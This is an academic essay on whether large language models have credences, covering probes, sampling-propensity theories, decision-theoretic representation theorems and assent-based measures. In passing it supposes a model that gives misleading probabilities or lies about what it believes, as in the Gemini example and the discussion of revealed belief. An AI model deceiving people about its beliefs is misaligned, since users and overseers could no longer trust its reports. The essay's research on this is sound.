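When a stated probability and a choice disagree, the stated probability may be wrong. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes tests based on representation theorems, some of which require data only on choices. A representation theorem shows that behaviour follows certain rules if and only if some set of probabilities, some utility function, or both could account for it. If a model's answers obey the rules, no further test of those answers can show that they are irrational in that sense.

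Andrews discusses three such theorems. De Finetti's is the Dutch book result for stated probabilities. Afriat's gives the conditions under which a shopper's choices at different prices fit a single utility function. A 2015 theorem by Echenique and Saito covers beliefs and preferences together, so it is the most useful for finding out whether any credence guides a model's choices.

Suppose a model spends a budget on tickets that pay $1 if it rains and tickets that pay $1 if it stays dry. It buys more rain tickets when both cost 50 cents, but more dry tickets when rain tickets cost 30 cents and dry tickets cost 70 cents. Unless the model likes risk for its own sake, the first purchase requires a credence in rain of at least 0.5 and the second requires one of at most 0.3, so no single credence fits both. If the purchases had been consistent, a researcher could have checked whether the model's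 stated probability of rain was among the credences that fit them. Andrews knows of no study that has applied this theorem to language models.

Andrews recommends giving the model one fixed role for each set of questions, such as a forecaster assessing the weather. The theorems describe a single decision maker, and it is unclear whether a model should give the same probabilities when it plays different characters. Answers pooled from a cautious forecaster and a reckless gambler could be incoherent even if each character's answers were coherent. Roles can also make answers within a set less consistent. Andrews cites a study in which models told to act as specialists, such as biotechnology experts, made less consistent purchases.

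Inconsistencies between different wordings of a question count as violations in this proposal. This standard is harsh on a sampling account, because a Bayesian sampler that drew fresh samples for each purchase would sometimes fail it by chance. Passing would also not show that the credences are accurate.

### Reading beliefs from activations

As a network processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes only these activations as input. Researchers usually train it on activations from sentences they have labelled true or false. It outputs a number between 0 and 1, which some researchers treat as the model's credence.

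In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used probes to study how well a model's beliefs hold up alongside its others. They tested 12 open models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. For each statement, their probe divided probability among "true", "false" and "neither". "Neither" was meant for statements about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk. A statement counted as a belief if "true" was the most probable verdict. For each belief *P*, they then probed sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*", where *x* was another statement the model did not disbelieve. The stability of *P* is the share of these sentences for which the probability of "true" stays above a threshold, set at the lowest probability of "true" among the model's beliefs.

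Average stability was typically 0.88 for cities, 0.74 for word meanings and 0.71 for medicines. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs shifted more when a user challenged them than more stable ones with similar probabilities, although the difference was statistically clear in only 11.

In every combination, the probabilities were exactly coherent for at most 0.21% of the pairs of statements. But most pairs were close, and the typical adjustment needed to make the probabilities coherent was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for word meanings. If having credences requires only approximate coherence, these adjustments are more relevant than the 0.21%.

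The strict test also depends on an unusual logic in which "Given *x*, *P*" is true only if *P* is true, and so can never be more probable than *P*. But the ordinary conditional probability of *P* given *x* is often higher than the probability of *P*. For example, learning that a city is in Europe makes it more likely to be in France. A probe that tracked ordinary conditional probabilities would therefore often fail the test. Dies and colleagues describe their numbers as estimates of how strongly a network's internal state supports a claim, not as direct observations of credences.

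### What a probe might be tracking

Other researchers doubt that probes find beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on the activations of Meta's LLaMA 30B and tested them on topics left out of training. The probes classified 81–83% of scientific statements correctly, but only 37–41% of negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Adding the original statements and some negated ones about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements only to 53–60%. The probes had apparently learned something that correlates with truth in simple sentences but not in negated ones.

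More varied training data might fix the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann think a deeper problem would remain. Researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, and most of those are also widely accepted. A probe could therefore score well by detecting whether a sentence is "true and commonly believed" or easy to verify online. A statement on a disputed question can be true without having either property, but researchers have no reliable labels for such statements.

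Another method trains a probe without labels so that the probabilities it gives a statement and its negation sum to 1. Levinstein and Herrmann found that such probes were right only 50–57% of the time, mostly because they had learned to detect the word "not". Even without that error, coherence would not be enough to identify truth, because the probability that a sentence is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, also equals 1. The training also penalises probabilities near 0.5, so a probe scores better by outputting 0.99 and 0.01 than 0.60 and 0.40, whatever the model's credences are.

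Even an accurate probe might not reveal beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle doesn't believe them and trades on his own views. Similarly, a probe learns to use a network's activations in whatever way makes its predictions accurate. To show that the probe has found a belief, researchers must also show that the network uses the same information.

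Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, later made this one of their conditions for belief. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, report that large models meet several of these conditions. They found moderate coherence, and shifting activations in the direction a probe had identified reliably changed the models' behaviour. The change in behaviour is a good reply to the uncle example because it shows that the network uses what the probe finds. But a network could also use a representation of what people commonly believe, so the result does not settle whether the probe has found the model's own beliefs.

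Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had less success in changing behaviour. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, move through a text maze where it had to fetch a key and unlock a door. Before the model reasoned about a move, probes identified with 100% accuracy whether it had the key. Editing the model's activations gave little control over its moves, but inserting reasoning text from a different decision redirected them.

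They also estimated how much value the model lost by not choosing the best move, given the state of the maze that the probes read from its activations. Reasoning reduced this loss from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the probes' readings became less precise. The 0.467 figure is doubtful because the researchers had to infer what the model valued from its moves, and before reasoning their estimate correctly predicted only 29% of new moves, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Three individual failures are easier to interpret. In each, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then chose to walk into it.

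## The philosophical proposal that credences are propensities to sample

Researchers use probes to look for a credence in a network's state at one moment. The philosopher Icard proposes that some credences are instead tendencies of a process of imagining how things might be. Someone who pictures a kitchen will usually include a sink. On this proposal, their credence that a kitchen has a sink is the chance that the next kitchen they picture will have one. Icard calls this chance a sampling propensity. It is objective in the same way as a roulette wheel's 1/38 chance of landing on 7.

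Ramsey identified a degree of belief with how far a person is prepared to act on the belief. Icard identifies it instead with an internal propensity to generate cases. The underlying probability θ in the Bayesian sampler is such a propensity, so Icard's proposal gives a reason to call θ a credence.

Icard defines credence only by three core conditions. Any quantity that fits the rules of probability counts as a credence if it captures the agent's viewpoint, responds to evidence, and guides action together with the agent's desires.

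Proponents need to defend the claim that the distribution of cases a person imagines represents that person's own uncertainty. Nobody doubts that people can imagine cases, and any random process has some distribution of outputs, so these two facts don't establish the claim.

### A small network that imagines rooms

Icard's example is a network with five units, one each for a chair, a lamp, a window, a stove and a sink. Each unit is on or off, so every state of the network describes a room. A weight connects each pair of units, and it is positive if the two things tend to occur together and negative if they tend not to. At each step the network picks a unit at random and turns it on with probability

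$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-n}}$$

where *n* is the sum of its weights to the units that are currently on. Otherwise the unit goes off.

Suppose the lamp and window are on and the stove and sink are off. The chair's weights to the lamp and window are 1.1 and 0.9, so *n* is 2 and the chair comes on with probability 0.88. If the stove and sink are on too, each adds −1.1, and the probability falls to 0.45.

After many steps, the state of the network is a random draw from a fixed distribution over rooms. About 30% of these rooms contain a stove. Holding the sink unit on makes the network generate only rooms with sinks, and 56% of those have a stove. The chance of a chair is 0.81 in a room with a window and a lamp and 0.24 in a room with a stove and a sink, but none of these four numbers appears in the network.

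A person with such a network could answer questions by generating *R* cases and giving the most common answer. To say whether a room with a stove also has a sink, they would fix the stove as present, generate three rooms and go with the majority. Icard expects them to answer "yes" with very high probability, but with these weights they would do so only about 60% of the time.

When more is at stake, the person can add up how good each option would be across the imagined cases. Someone deciding whether to walk home under a cloudy sky might imagine five evenings, two of them rainy. If walking is 3 points better than the bus on a dry evening and 6 points worse on a wet one, walking comes out 3 points worse in total, so they take the bus even though most of the evenings they imagined were dry.

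### Complexity, precision and coherence

The philosopher Gilbert Harman objected that nobody could update beliefs by the rules of probability, because they would need a probability for every combination of claims. If a room may or may not contain each of five items, there are 32 possible rooms and 80 conditional probabilities. With 40 items, there are over a trillion possible rooms. Icard's network uses one weight for each pair of items, so it needs only ten weights for five items, and a similar network for 40 items would need 780. But pairwise weights cannot capture every pattern. For example, sinks and chairs rarely go together, except perhaps in rooms with a minibar, and representing that exception requires a richer model.

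Sampling also avoids some calculation. Under standard assumptions in computer science, a machine can sample efficiently from some distributions whose probabilities it cannot compute efficiently. But Davis points out in *Rational representations of uncertainty* that for many common inference problems, even an approximate solution of fixed accuracy is intractable.

Another worry is that credences seem too vague to be numbers. Asking whether someone's credence that a room contains a chair is 0.81 or 0.81001 sounds absurd. Icard replies that a propensity can have an exact value that nobody can observe, including the person who has it. Someone would have to imagine about six billion rooms to tell those two values apart reliably.

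Propensities over a single set of outcomes are automatically coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. For example, the network generates a room with a stove 30% of the time and a room with both a stove and a sink 17% of the time. The second figure can't exceed the first, because every room with both has a stove. Answers based on a new sample of rooms for each question can still be incoherent, as in the Linda example. People may also be incoherent because they build a different mental model for each question or use the right model in the wrong way.

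Icard therefore sees no point in asking whether credences of this kind ought to be coherent. When someone gives a higher number for words ending in "ing" than for words with "n" as the second-last letter, the fault lies in their method of answering. If that is right, incoherent answers do not show that someone lacks credences. The question becomes whether a single process produces the answers to related questions.

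### Good's two kinds of probability

I. J. Good reserved the term "subjective probability" for degrees of belief that are considered and consistent, so he would not have applied it to these propensities. A doctor might see a patient whose sore throat could come from strep or a virus. The doctor's first hunch about the cause shows in what they say and do, and Good called this a psychological probability. The doctor might then reach a subjective probability by looking up figures for similar patients, running a test and applying Bayes' rule.

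Icard's account covers the hunch but not the calculation. Icard and Good can both be right about the same doctor, because Good inferred hunches from behaviour, which is often incoherent, while Icard looks for coherent chances in the process that produces the behaviour.

Good's distinction also applies to language models that write out a formula and fill in the numbers, as Gemma did with the invented families of proteins. Their answers resemble Good's subjective probabilities. Coherent answers of this kind show that the model can calculate, but they give little evidence about its propensities before it calculates.

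### Judgments that do not come from samples

Some confident judgments do not come from imagining cases. Icard finds it very likely that P differs from NP, which would mean that computers can quickly check solutions to some problems that they cannot quickly solve. Icard bases this confidence on expert opinion and mathematical evidence, and cannot picture more situations in which P and NP differ than in which they are equal.

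For other judgments, people could easily imagine cases but seem not to use them. If a die has five red sides and one green, almost everyone will guess red for the next roll. Someone who imagined three rolls and went with the majority would guess green 7% of the time. (Icard's figure of one in 54 is too low.) *Why Be Random?* does argue that random choice provably helps an agent with limited memory, even one that is otherwise ideal. But Icard can say only roughly when people sample. They probably do so when a problem is hard but not too hard, and when they have a rich intuitive model of the subject.

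A sampler can also be biased. A hiker who sees a snake thinks first of dangerous snakes, even if most snakes in the area are harmless. Lieder and colleagues suggested that people oversample extreme outcomes to avoid overlooking them. By their estimate, a driver deciding whether to send a text would need 700 million unbiased samples for an even chance of imagining a disaster, whereas one sample weighted by importance would almost certainly include it.

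Icard acknowledges that this raises a doubt about the whole proposal. If credences are propensities, there seems to be no truer credence for the biased sampler to distort. Icard tentatively answers that the hiker's distorted propensity does represent their uncertainty, because it guides what they do. By contrast, a hiker who keeps imagining that the snake recites Shakespeare will not act on the thought, so that propensity is not a credence. However, the hiker would also step back if they thought a bite unlikely but badly wanted to avoid one, so we cannot tell from the behaviour alone which number is the credence.

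Even an accurate sampler needs time. If Icard's network starts from an empty room, the chance that the stove is on after one step is 10%, compared with 30% in the long run. *Bayesian Models of the Mind* adopts Icard's idea under the name "sampling encoding" and states it as

$$P(A)=Ch(A)$$

where *Ch* is the objective chance that the system draws an outcome in which *A* is true. It also describes algorithms in which this chance changes at every step and gradually approaches the right value. For such a system, the credence depends on how long the process has run.

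Researchers usually see only people's answers, and different processes can produce the same answers. If 70% of people choose one option, everyone may have a 70% propensity to choose it and have drawn one sample, or 70% of people may choose it every time. A person might also calculate exact probabilities and then choose at random in proportion to them, which would produce the same choices as drawing one sample. Icard finds this less plausible for brains, because calculating the probabilities is often the hard part. But language models do produce tokens this way, since the network calculates the probabilities before the random draw.

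### Which part of a sampling mind is the credence?

Aronowitz, in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, argues that the same sampling process supports two incompatible accounts of what an agent believes or wants. A diner might slightly prefer eggplant to Xi'an noodles, then notice Lanzhou noodles on the menu, like them less than the Xi'an noodles, and order the Xi'an noodles. On one account, the diner has fixed preferences but can consult them only through noisy samples, and seeing the extra dish gave the diner a hint about how good the Xi'an noodles are. On the other, the preferences are dispositions to sample, and they change with the menu. Both accounts use the same mathematics and predict the same orders.

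Icard holds that credences are dispositions to sample. On this view, a person always acts on their credences, but the credences may shift with context. If credences are instead a hidden probability distribution, they can be perfectly coherent, but the person will not always act on them.

Aronowitz doubts that evidence can easily decide between these accounts. Decision theory describes what an ideal agent does but not the agent's inner parts, and a brain scan cannot locate a credence until someone has said what would count as one. Simplicity helps in extreme cases, since very consistent behaviour favours a hidden distribution and very erratic behaviour favours dispositions. The kind of error also matters. Repeated sampling removes noise, which fits the idea of a hidden distribution behind a barrier, but it does not remove some biases.

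Both accounts give the same number, θ, for a Bayesian sampler that draws unbiased cases. They give different numbers when the search for cases is biased, as with the "ing" words.

Other writers have used similar evidence to argue against credences. Norby, in *Uncertainty without all the doubt*, concludes that people's apparent degrees of belief vary too much to explain what they do, and proposes a "filter theory" instead. The Brains Blog describes Norby's target as the "storage hypothesis", on which degrees of belief are stable attitudes that explain decisions. *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory* (2013) likewise warns that the number a person gives may have little to do with their state of mind before they were asked. Icard can accept that people store no such numbers and still count the propensity to sample as a credence. Researchers at the University of Warwick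 share Icard's interest in sampling but suggest that brains may not represent probabilities at all. The disagreement is partly about whether a brain represents a probability when it samples with that probability but doesn't store it.

Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, raises a problem about coherence. People shown a tower of bricks sometimes judged it more probable that the tower would fall and the red bricks would land in front of the blue ones than that it would fall at all. Defenders of the view that people simulate the physics explained this by supposing that people sometimes simulate only part of the scene. Levy replies that such a process may explain the mistake but is not rational by the standards of probability theory. Simulating only part of the scene also weakens Icard's guarantee of coherence, because the guarantee holds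 only if the answers come from one process, and someone who simulates different bricks for each question is using two.

### Four candidates in a language model

Icard's proposal is about people, but it might also apply to several processes in language models. Suppose a model has to judge whether a textile plant will close.

| Propensity over | What one draw would be | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
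| Answer words | The token "Yes" | Read the next-token distribution |
| Meanings of answers | Any reply that amounts to "it will close" | Repeat the question and group the replies |
| Imagined cases | A scenario in the reasoning text in which the plant closes | Count scenarios over many runs |
| A hidden event | A closure generated inside the network | Infer it from answers or activations |

The propensity over answer words is the easiest to measure but fits the proposal worst. It responds to evidence, but also to irrelevant text, as Kim and Kang showed by changing what came before a fixed answer. It reflects how people phrase replies as well as how likely the closure is, so it captures the model's viewpoint only loosely. In Icard's account, the credence is the propensity to produce samples, before any rule uses them to pick an answer. The chance of an answer matches the credence if the answer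 rests on one sample, but taking the majority of several samples exaggerates the credence, as in the button task.

Grouping replies by meaning removes differences that are only in wording, so it better captures the model's viewpoint. Good evidence also raises confidence measured this way. The measure is weaker at explaining action, because replies in a hundred separate chats don't influence one another or a decision the model makes in another chat. The user can also change the frequencies by changing the temperature. If a model answers and then decides within one chat, the answer could guide the decision, but the model would be acting on whichever answer it happened to sample.

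Cases imagined in reasoning text are closest to what Icard had in mind, because they come before the answer and can affect it. But a list of scenarios is not a random sample, because reasoning tends to mention each possibility once, however probable it is. For example, a model may list pumping up a flat tyre, replacing it and taking it to a shop. Counting each scenario as a sample would give each option a probability of one third, even if the model treats pumping as far more likely. Counting only the first scenario in each of many runs would be better, but a model may start with the scenario most worth discussing, as the hiker does with the snake.

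Zhu and Griffiths suggested the hidden event, with an underlying θ behind the model's answers. When a model answers immediately, nothing inside the network varies at random, so there is no chance of the kind Icard identifies with credence. The network could still encode a probability directly. Icard describes an experiment by Yang and Shadlen in which monkeys saw a series of shapes, each counting as evidence for looking left or right. The firing rates of certain neurons tracked the log-odds of the two options and predicted the monkeys' choices. If activations in a language model work similarly, they might meet all three conditions without being sampling propensities.

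Icard's proposal is most promising for models that reason through cases before answering. Researchers would first have to show that cases appear in a model's reasoning in proportion to how likely the model takes them to be, and that changing those cases changes the model's decisions.

### One propensity or many

If a model's answers about the plant change with the wording of the question, the model could have a different propensity for each wording. Icard similarly accepts that people's propensities vary with time and context. But some wordings may change only how the model turns a propensity into an answer.

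The weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's tests that set a higher threshold for bets are an example. Their choices under each framing still rose with the same inferred number, as if they were comparing one credence with different thresholds. Giving each case two numbers instead of one did not detectably improve Smolin and Wilder's predictions of the replies. For the strongest models, rules learned from two framings predicted choices under a third. One number per case seems to be enough in the areas tested, which were kidney disease, hidden roles in the game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments.

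Other wordings may change which cases are sampled, as when "heart attack, cancer or other natural causes" starts a search among common causes of death. To test whether this creates two propensities in a language model, a researcher could ask for probabilities and bets using both this wording and "natural causes" alone. If each bet followed the probability stated in the same wording rather than the one stated in the other, the model would have two working estimates of the same thing. Each estimate could belong to a coherent set, but the two sets need not agree. Averaging the estimates would produce one number, but that number would depend on which wordings the researcher included and how much weight each received.

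Reasoning further complicates the attribution of credences, because different runs of the same model can reach different views of a case. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether a belief belongs to the trained model, to a single run or to a character the model adopts. On Icard's view, the trained model could have one propensity before it reasons, and each run could have a different one once it has written some reasoning.

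### Can hidden probabilities explain any answers?

A critic might object that anyone can rescue a model's answers by positing hidden coherent probabilities, which is true if the defender may choose θ, *N* and β afresh for every question. Even with one mental sample per answer, some choice of θ and β will match almost any mean and variance. A model that always answers 0.30 could have a θ of 0 and a β of 0.75. Smolin and Wilder recognise the same danger in their own method, since a single number could encode any behaviour if the rules linking it to replies were flexible enough. They therefore require that a stronger belief never make the matching action less likely.

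The Bayesian sampler can be refuted because it uses the same *N* and β for many questions. Suppose we repeatedly ask for the probability of each of two events, of both, of either, and of each without the other. The answers to these six questions give six means and six variances. The sampler has only three free underlying probabilities, plus *N* and β, to match these twelve numbers, so it rules out many patterns of answers.

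| Pattern in repeated answers | What it would count against |
|---|---|
| The averages for an event and its negation do not sum to 1 | A symmetric prior, or coherent underlying probabilities |
| Answers differ between questions and are clearly biased, but never vary when repeated | Sampling as the source of the bias |
| Many answers fall below *d* or above 1−*d* | A prior of that strength, though cases might still be misread |
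| The average for "A and B" is above 0.5 and also above the average for A | The explanation that people draw fewer cases for compound questions |
| The probabilities stay incoherent after a correction based on the scatter of the answers | A single coherent set of probabilities behind the answers |

Newer models have already produced some of these patterns on linked questions. But most of these patterns are evidence against the combination of coherence and a particular sampling process, so a model that fails the test might have coherent credences and not sample. The last pattern is the most direct evidence against coherence, but only if we already know from the variance curve that the answers behave like a sampler's.

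Icard's proposal is harder to refute than the Bayesian sampler because it does not specify a sampling algorithm. Icard admits that the many possible algorithms give researchers extra freedom in fitting data. Aronowitz adds that if theorists choose an interpretation because it makes an agent more rational, they cannot then use it to settle how rational the agent is. A defender could also respond to each failure by giving another wording its own propensities, which adds three more free probabilities for every pair of events. The hidden probabilities would remain coherent, but they would no longer help predict how the model will answer the next wording.

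## Other theories of credence and their verdicts on language models

On Icard's proposal, a credence is a tendency to imagine some cases more often than others. Other theories identify credences with patterns of preference, causes of behaviour or beliefs about probability. Most of these theories predate language models, so what they imply about these models depends on how one applies them. They also differ over which inconsistencies matter, so a model might have credences on one theory but not on another.

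### Preferences that fit a probability

The statistician Leonard Savage derived credences from preferences. Suppose you can choose between a bet that pays $10 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays $10 if you draw a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If you prefer the bet on rain when 29 of the balls are red, but prefer the bet on the urn when 31 are red, your credence in rain is about 0.30.

Savage's theorem extends this idea to all of an agent's choices. As Keeling and Street summarise it, if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, exactly one set of credences represents the agent as maximising expected utility. One axiom is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Another, the sure-thing principle, implies that if you would walk home on learning that it will rain, and also on learning that it will stay dry, you should walk when you don't know which.

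This theory is attractive because it doesn't rely on what agents say about themselves. If a model's stated probability is 60% but it always bets as if the chance were 30%, its credence is 0.3 and the stated figure is wrong. The theory can also ignore incoherent reports, but incoherent choices are a problem because the theorem covers only agents who obey every axiom. People often break the axioms, so a defender has to allow approximate fits, and the theorem gives no standard for how close they must be.

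Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that betting can reveal a language model's beliefs, because the model can't receive the winnings and may not want them. This reason seems insufficient, since a broker who invests a client's money according to the client's instructions still reveals a view of the market. Smolin and Wilder found that the strongest models' choices stayed close to the thresholds implied by their instructions, so those models might have credences on Savage's theory.

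The main objection is that different credences can fit the same choices. Suppose someone is indifferent between $10 if it rains and $10 if it stays dry. They may think rain and dry weather equally likely. Or they may have a credence of 1/3 in rain but value the money twice as much when it rains, because they will need a taxi. Savage gets a unique set of credences by assuming that a prize is worth the same to the agent whatever happens. This assumption is hard to check in a language model, whose values are even less clear than a person's.

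### The best interpretation of behaviour

The philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis started from the problem of interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language. The interpreter has to assume that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. On this view, an agent has beliefs and desires if attributing them makes good sense of what the agent says and does. Beliefs and desires have to be attributed together, because someone carrying an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sunshine and want to look foolish. We choose the first explanation because it makes the person seem more reasonable.

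Wilder made a similar argument about language models in 2026. Any behaviour fits some combination of beliefs and desires, if we allow strange enough ones. For example, Gemini's answers of 35% for a blockade of Taiwan and 88% for no blockade would be rational if it wanted to mislead people about one of them. Wilder concludes that we need some standard of what a rational agent would believe and do, even though no real agent fully meets it. Being predictable is not enough to count as having beliefs, since clocks are predictable and don't have any.

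Wilder thinks it is useful to say that strong models have beliefs, at least in simple decision tasks. In these tasks, they nearly meet the requirement that a belief include everything the model knows about the outcome.

The argument gives some support to premise 1 of the argument from inconsistency, that having credences requires approximate coherence. But it mainly concerns when we are entitled to attribute beliefs, and a system too disordered to interpret might still have credences that nobody could identify. Davidson would deny this, because he thinks isolated "beliefs" that don't fit together are not beliefs at all.

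Lewis was more lenient about mistakes, and held that we should even attribute errors that we would have made ourselves with the same evidence and training. An interpreter who followed him would expect a model trained on human writing to make some human mistakes, perhaps including conjunction errors, and could still attribute credences to it.

Critics reply that what happens inside a system matters too. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. We could easily interpret it as a rational person, but it would only be looking up replies.

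### States that cause behaviour

Many philosophers regard credences as real mental states that, together with desires, cause what people do. Keeling and Street argue that scientists who attribute confidence to language models mean it literally and usually have something like this kind of state in mind.

Keeling and Street consider two other readings of claims about a model's confidence. First, "The model is 75% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*" might be shorthand for a claim about token probabilities. But researchers attribute confidence in claims about films, not just in claims about which word comes next. Second, researchers might want only useful numbers, regardless of what produces them. Keeling and Street reply that many researchers want honest models, and that some warn that a model could be well calibrated merely by imitating a well-calibrated person. This warning makes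 sense only if the model's confidence is something beyond the numbers it gives.

If a state counts as a credence because of what it does, computers as well as brains could have credences, and a model could have them without being conscious. The best argument that a model does have credences is that they would explain its abilities. For example, if a model can find its way around a simulated building by typing commands and then describe the layout, that may be because it has degrees of confidence about where things are.

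Keeling and Street find it plausible but unproven that language models have credences, because statistical patterns in language might also explain the models' success. They also think probes leave the matter open. A probe can show that a network's activations carry information about which sentences are true, but so would the activations of a network whose desires happened to match the truth. And a state that marks sentences as true or false need not come in degrees, as credences do.

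In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident that models at least represent the world. They discuss a network that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes of its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. The researchers had also left a quarter of the game's possibilities out of the training data, and the network played equally well in those, so it had not simply memorised games.

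The difficulty for this theory is identifying which internal state is the credence. Many states carry information and affect what a network does, so picking out the right one requires an account of how a credence should behave. If that account includes coherence, it reintroduces premise 1. If it requires only that the state respond to evidence and help cause decisions, credences can be incoherent, but a state that never affects a decision is not a credence.

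### Credence as a basic notion

The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek reject definitions of credence in terms of choice. They imagine a Zen monk who has no preferences but is confident that the mountain across the valley is Everest. The monk would have no interest in any bet, yet seems to have credences. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that credence is a basic notion, which we understand through its connections with evidence, probability and action but can't define by any of them.

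This view leaves open whether language models have credences. Because it makes no single connection essential, a model could have credences even if its answers varied, broke the rules of probability or conflicted with its choices. But for the same reason, no test could establish that it has them. We can attribute credences to other people by assuming that they are like us, but that assumption is much less safe for a language model.

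Lennertz's *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (2025) raises another problem for treating credence as a basic kind of attitude. Suppose Amy thinks that if the mailman is at least twice as likely to be back from vacation as the post office is to have lost her package, then it is 50% likely that the package has arrived. This doesn't look like a degree of belief in any one claim. If the degree belongs to the attitude, we seem to need a new attitude that relates three claims, and others for more complicated thoughts. An ordinary belief is enough if the probabilities are part of what Amy believes.

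### Beliefs about probability

In *Belief about Probability* (2024), Buchanan and Dogramaci argue that having a credence of 0.7 in rain is simply believing that there is a 70% chance of rain. By "chance" they mean evidential probability, which is how well the evidence supports a claim. Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin to choose between a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin, and is about to toss the chosen one. It can land only one way, but if you don't know which coin was chosen, the evidential probability of heads is 1/2.

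The theory offers a simple explanation of why credences should be coherent. If you are 75% confident that it will rain and 75% confident that it won't, you hold two beliefs that contradict each other. Lennertz notes a gap in this explanation, which assumes that our everyday notion of probability obeys the mathematical rules.

This theory suggests looking for a language model's credences in the numbers it states. If a model believes anything, it could believe that the textile plant has a 70% chance of closing, and the probability of the token "Yes" would be only indirect evidence of that belief. Incoherent numbers might then express contradictory beliefs. Sommer and Lombrozo's experiments suggest that people sometimes hold contradictory beliefs, so incoherence would not show that a model has no credences. Determining whether a model has beliefs at all requires a different theory.

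A common objection concerns evidence that a person can't interpret. Suppose Amy knows that her package has arrived if and only if a certain enormous number is prime. Her evidence settles whether it has arrived, so she knows that the evidential probability is either 0 or 1. But she can't do the calculation, so a credence of 0.5 seems reasonable. That credence doesn't seem to be a belief that the evidential probability is 0.5.

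Buchanan and Dogramaci discuss a similar case in which a forecaster has taken a drug that disrupts their reading of the weather data. They reply that the forecaster's evidence includes the fact about the drug, so 0.5 may be the correct probability after all. Lennertz suggests instead that Amy accepts 0.5 as a basis for action without believing it is true.

Another objection is that someone could be confident of rain without having any concept of probability. Buchanan and Dogramaci answer that having a credence should be somewhat demanding. The objection is less of a problem for language models, which discuss probability fluently, though they may not understand it.

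### The Minimal Assent Connection

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, which they revised in November 2025, propose a definition made specifically for language models. They call it the Minimal Assent Connection. To find a model's credence in a claim *p*, a researcher enters "Is it the case that *p*?" and reads the probabilities of possible replies. Let as(*p*) be the total probability of replies that agree, such as "yes", "sure" or "I couldn't agree more", and let ds(*p*) be the total for replies that disagree. The credence is

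$$cr(p)=\frac{as(p)}{as(p)+ds(p)}$$

Suppose a model agrees with a claim with probability 0.56, disagrees with probability 0.14, and gives an evasive reply, such as "As an AI language model I cannot address this", with probability 0.30. The credence is then 0.56/(0.56 + 0.14), or 0.80. In practice, a researcher might approximate this by counting only "yes" and "no" answers.

This formula is the same as the third rule Keeling and Street considered for turning token probabilities into credences. They rejected it because it ignores replies such as "probably". Hofweber and colleagues exclude such replies on purpose because they want to test whether a model's hedging matches its confidence, and the test would be circular if the hedging helped define the confidence. They treat "I am quite sure that *p*" as agreement with *p* plus a comment on the speaker's state of mind, and count only the agreement.

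The formula works less well for replies that contain no plain "yes" or "no". Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.10 to "Yes", 0.02 to "No" and 0.88 to "Probably not". The formula gives it a credence of 0.83 (0.10 / 0.12), although it usually replies that the claim is probably false. The definition also doesn't explain why its wording of the question should be authoritative.

The definition doesn't require coherence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that the plant will close, and the question "Is it the case that the plant will not close?" gives 0.5. Hofweber and colleagues would say that the model has both credences and that they are incoherent. They think rationality requires agreement with "not *p*" to match disagreement with *p*, but that having credences does not, so they reject premise 1.

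However, the formula gives a number for any network that produces text, including an untrained one with random weights. That number measures the strength of a belief only if the network has beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues also limit the formula to "revealed" belief, because a model that lied would agree with statements it did not believe.

### Which models ought to be coherent

Hofweber and colleagues ask whether language models are irrational, like people who break the rules of rationality, or whether those rules don't apply to them, just as they don't apply to a toaster. Their answer depends on how developers trained the model.

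Hofweber and colleagues start from the idea that a false belief is defective just because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that you are the head chef at a French restaurant. When developers train a network only to predict text, its internal states are good if they help it predict well. Even if such a network contained a detailed picture of the world, it would not be a defect for that picture to be false if a simpler, false one predicted the text better. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such networks generally have no beliefs. On their view, the networks also need not be coherent, because the text they learn from is full of contradictions.

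Further training can change this. If people rate a model's answers partly for truthfulness, and developers use the ratings to adjust the model, its internal states may acquire the function of being true. The accuracy argument for coherence then applies to the model as it does to people. Giving the model camera input, or training it on text that developers select for its truth, might have the same effect. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that raters can reward only what they believe to be true.

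Herrmann and Levinstein think it is a mistake to infer how a system works from what it was trained to do. Evolution selected people for reproducing, not for having true beliefs, yet people track the truth about many things because it helps. A network might likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein think this could be enough for belief if the network uses the information in the right way. Hofweber and colleagues also require truth to be part of what the state is for.

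Even when the rules do apply, it is hard to tell whether a model is irrational. An incoherent model may be failing to meet the standard of truth, or it may be faithfully reproducing incoherent text. To distinguish these possibilities, Hofweber and others trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text whose coherence they could control. The model's probabilities seemed to track how incoherent the text was. This experiment is close to the one suggested earlier for testing whether models copy incoherence from people, and its result supports the idea that at least some of the incoherence comes from the text. Hofweber and colleagues take the result as a sign that rational norms have some effect on models.

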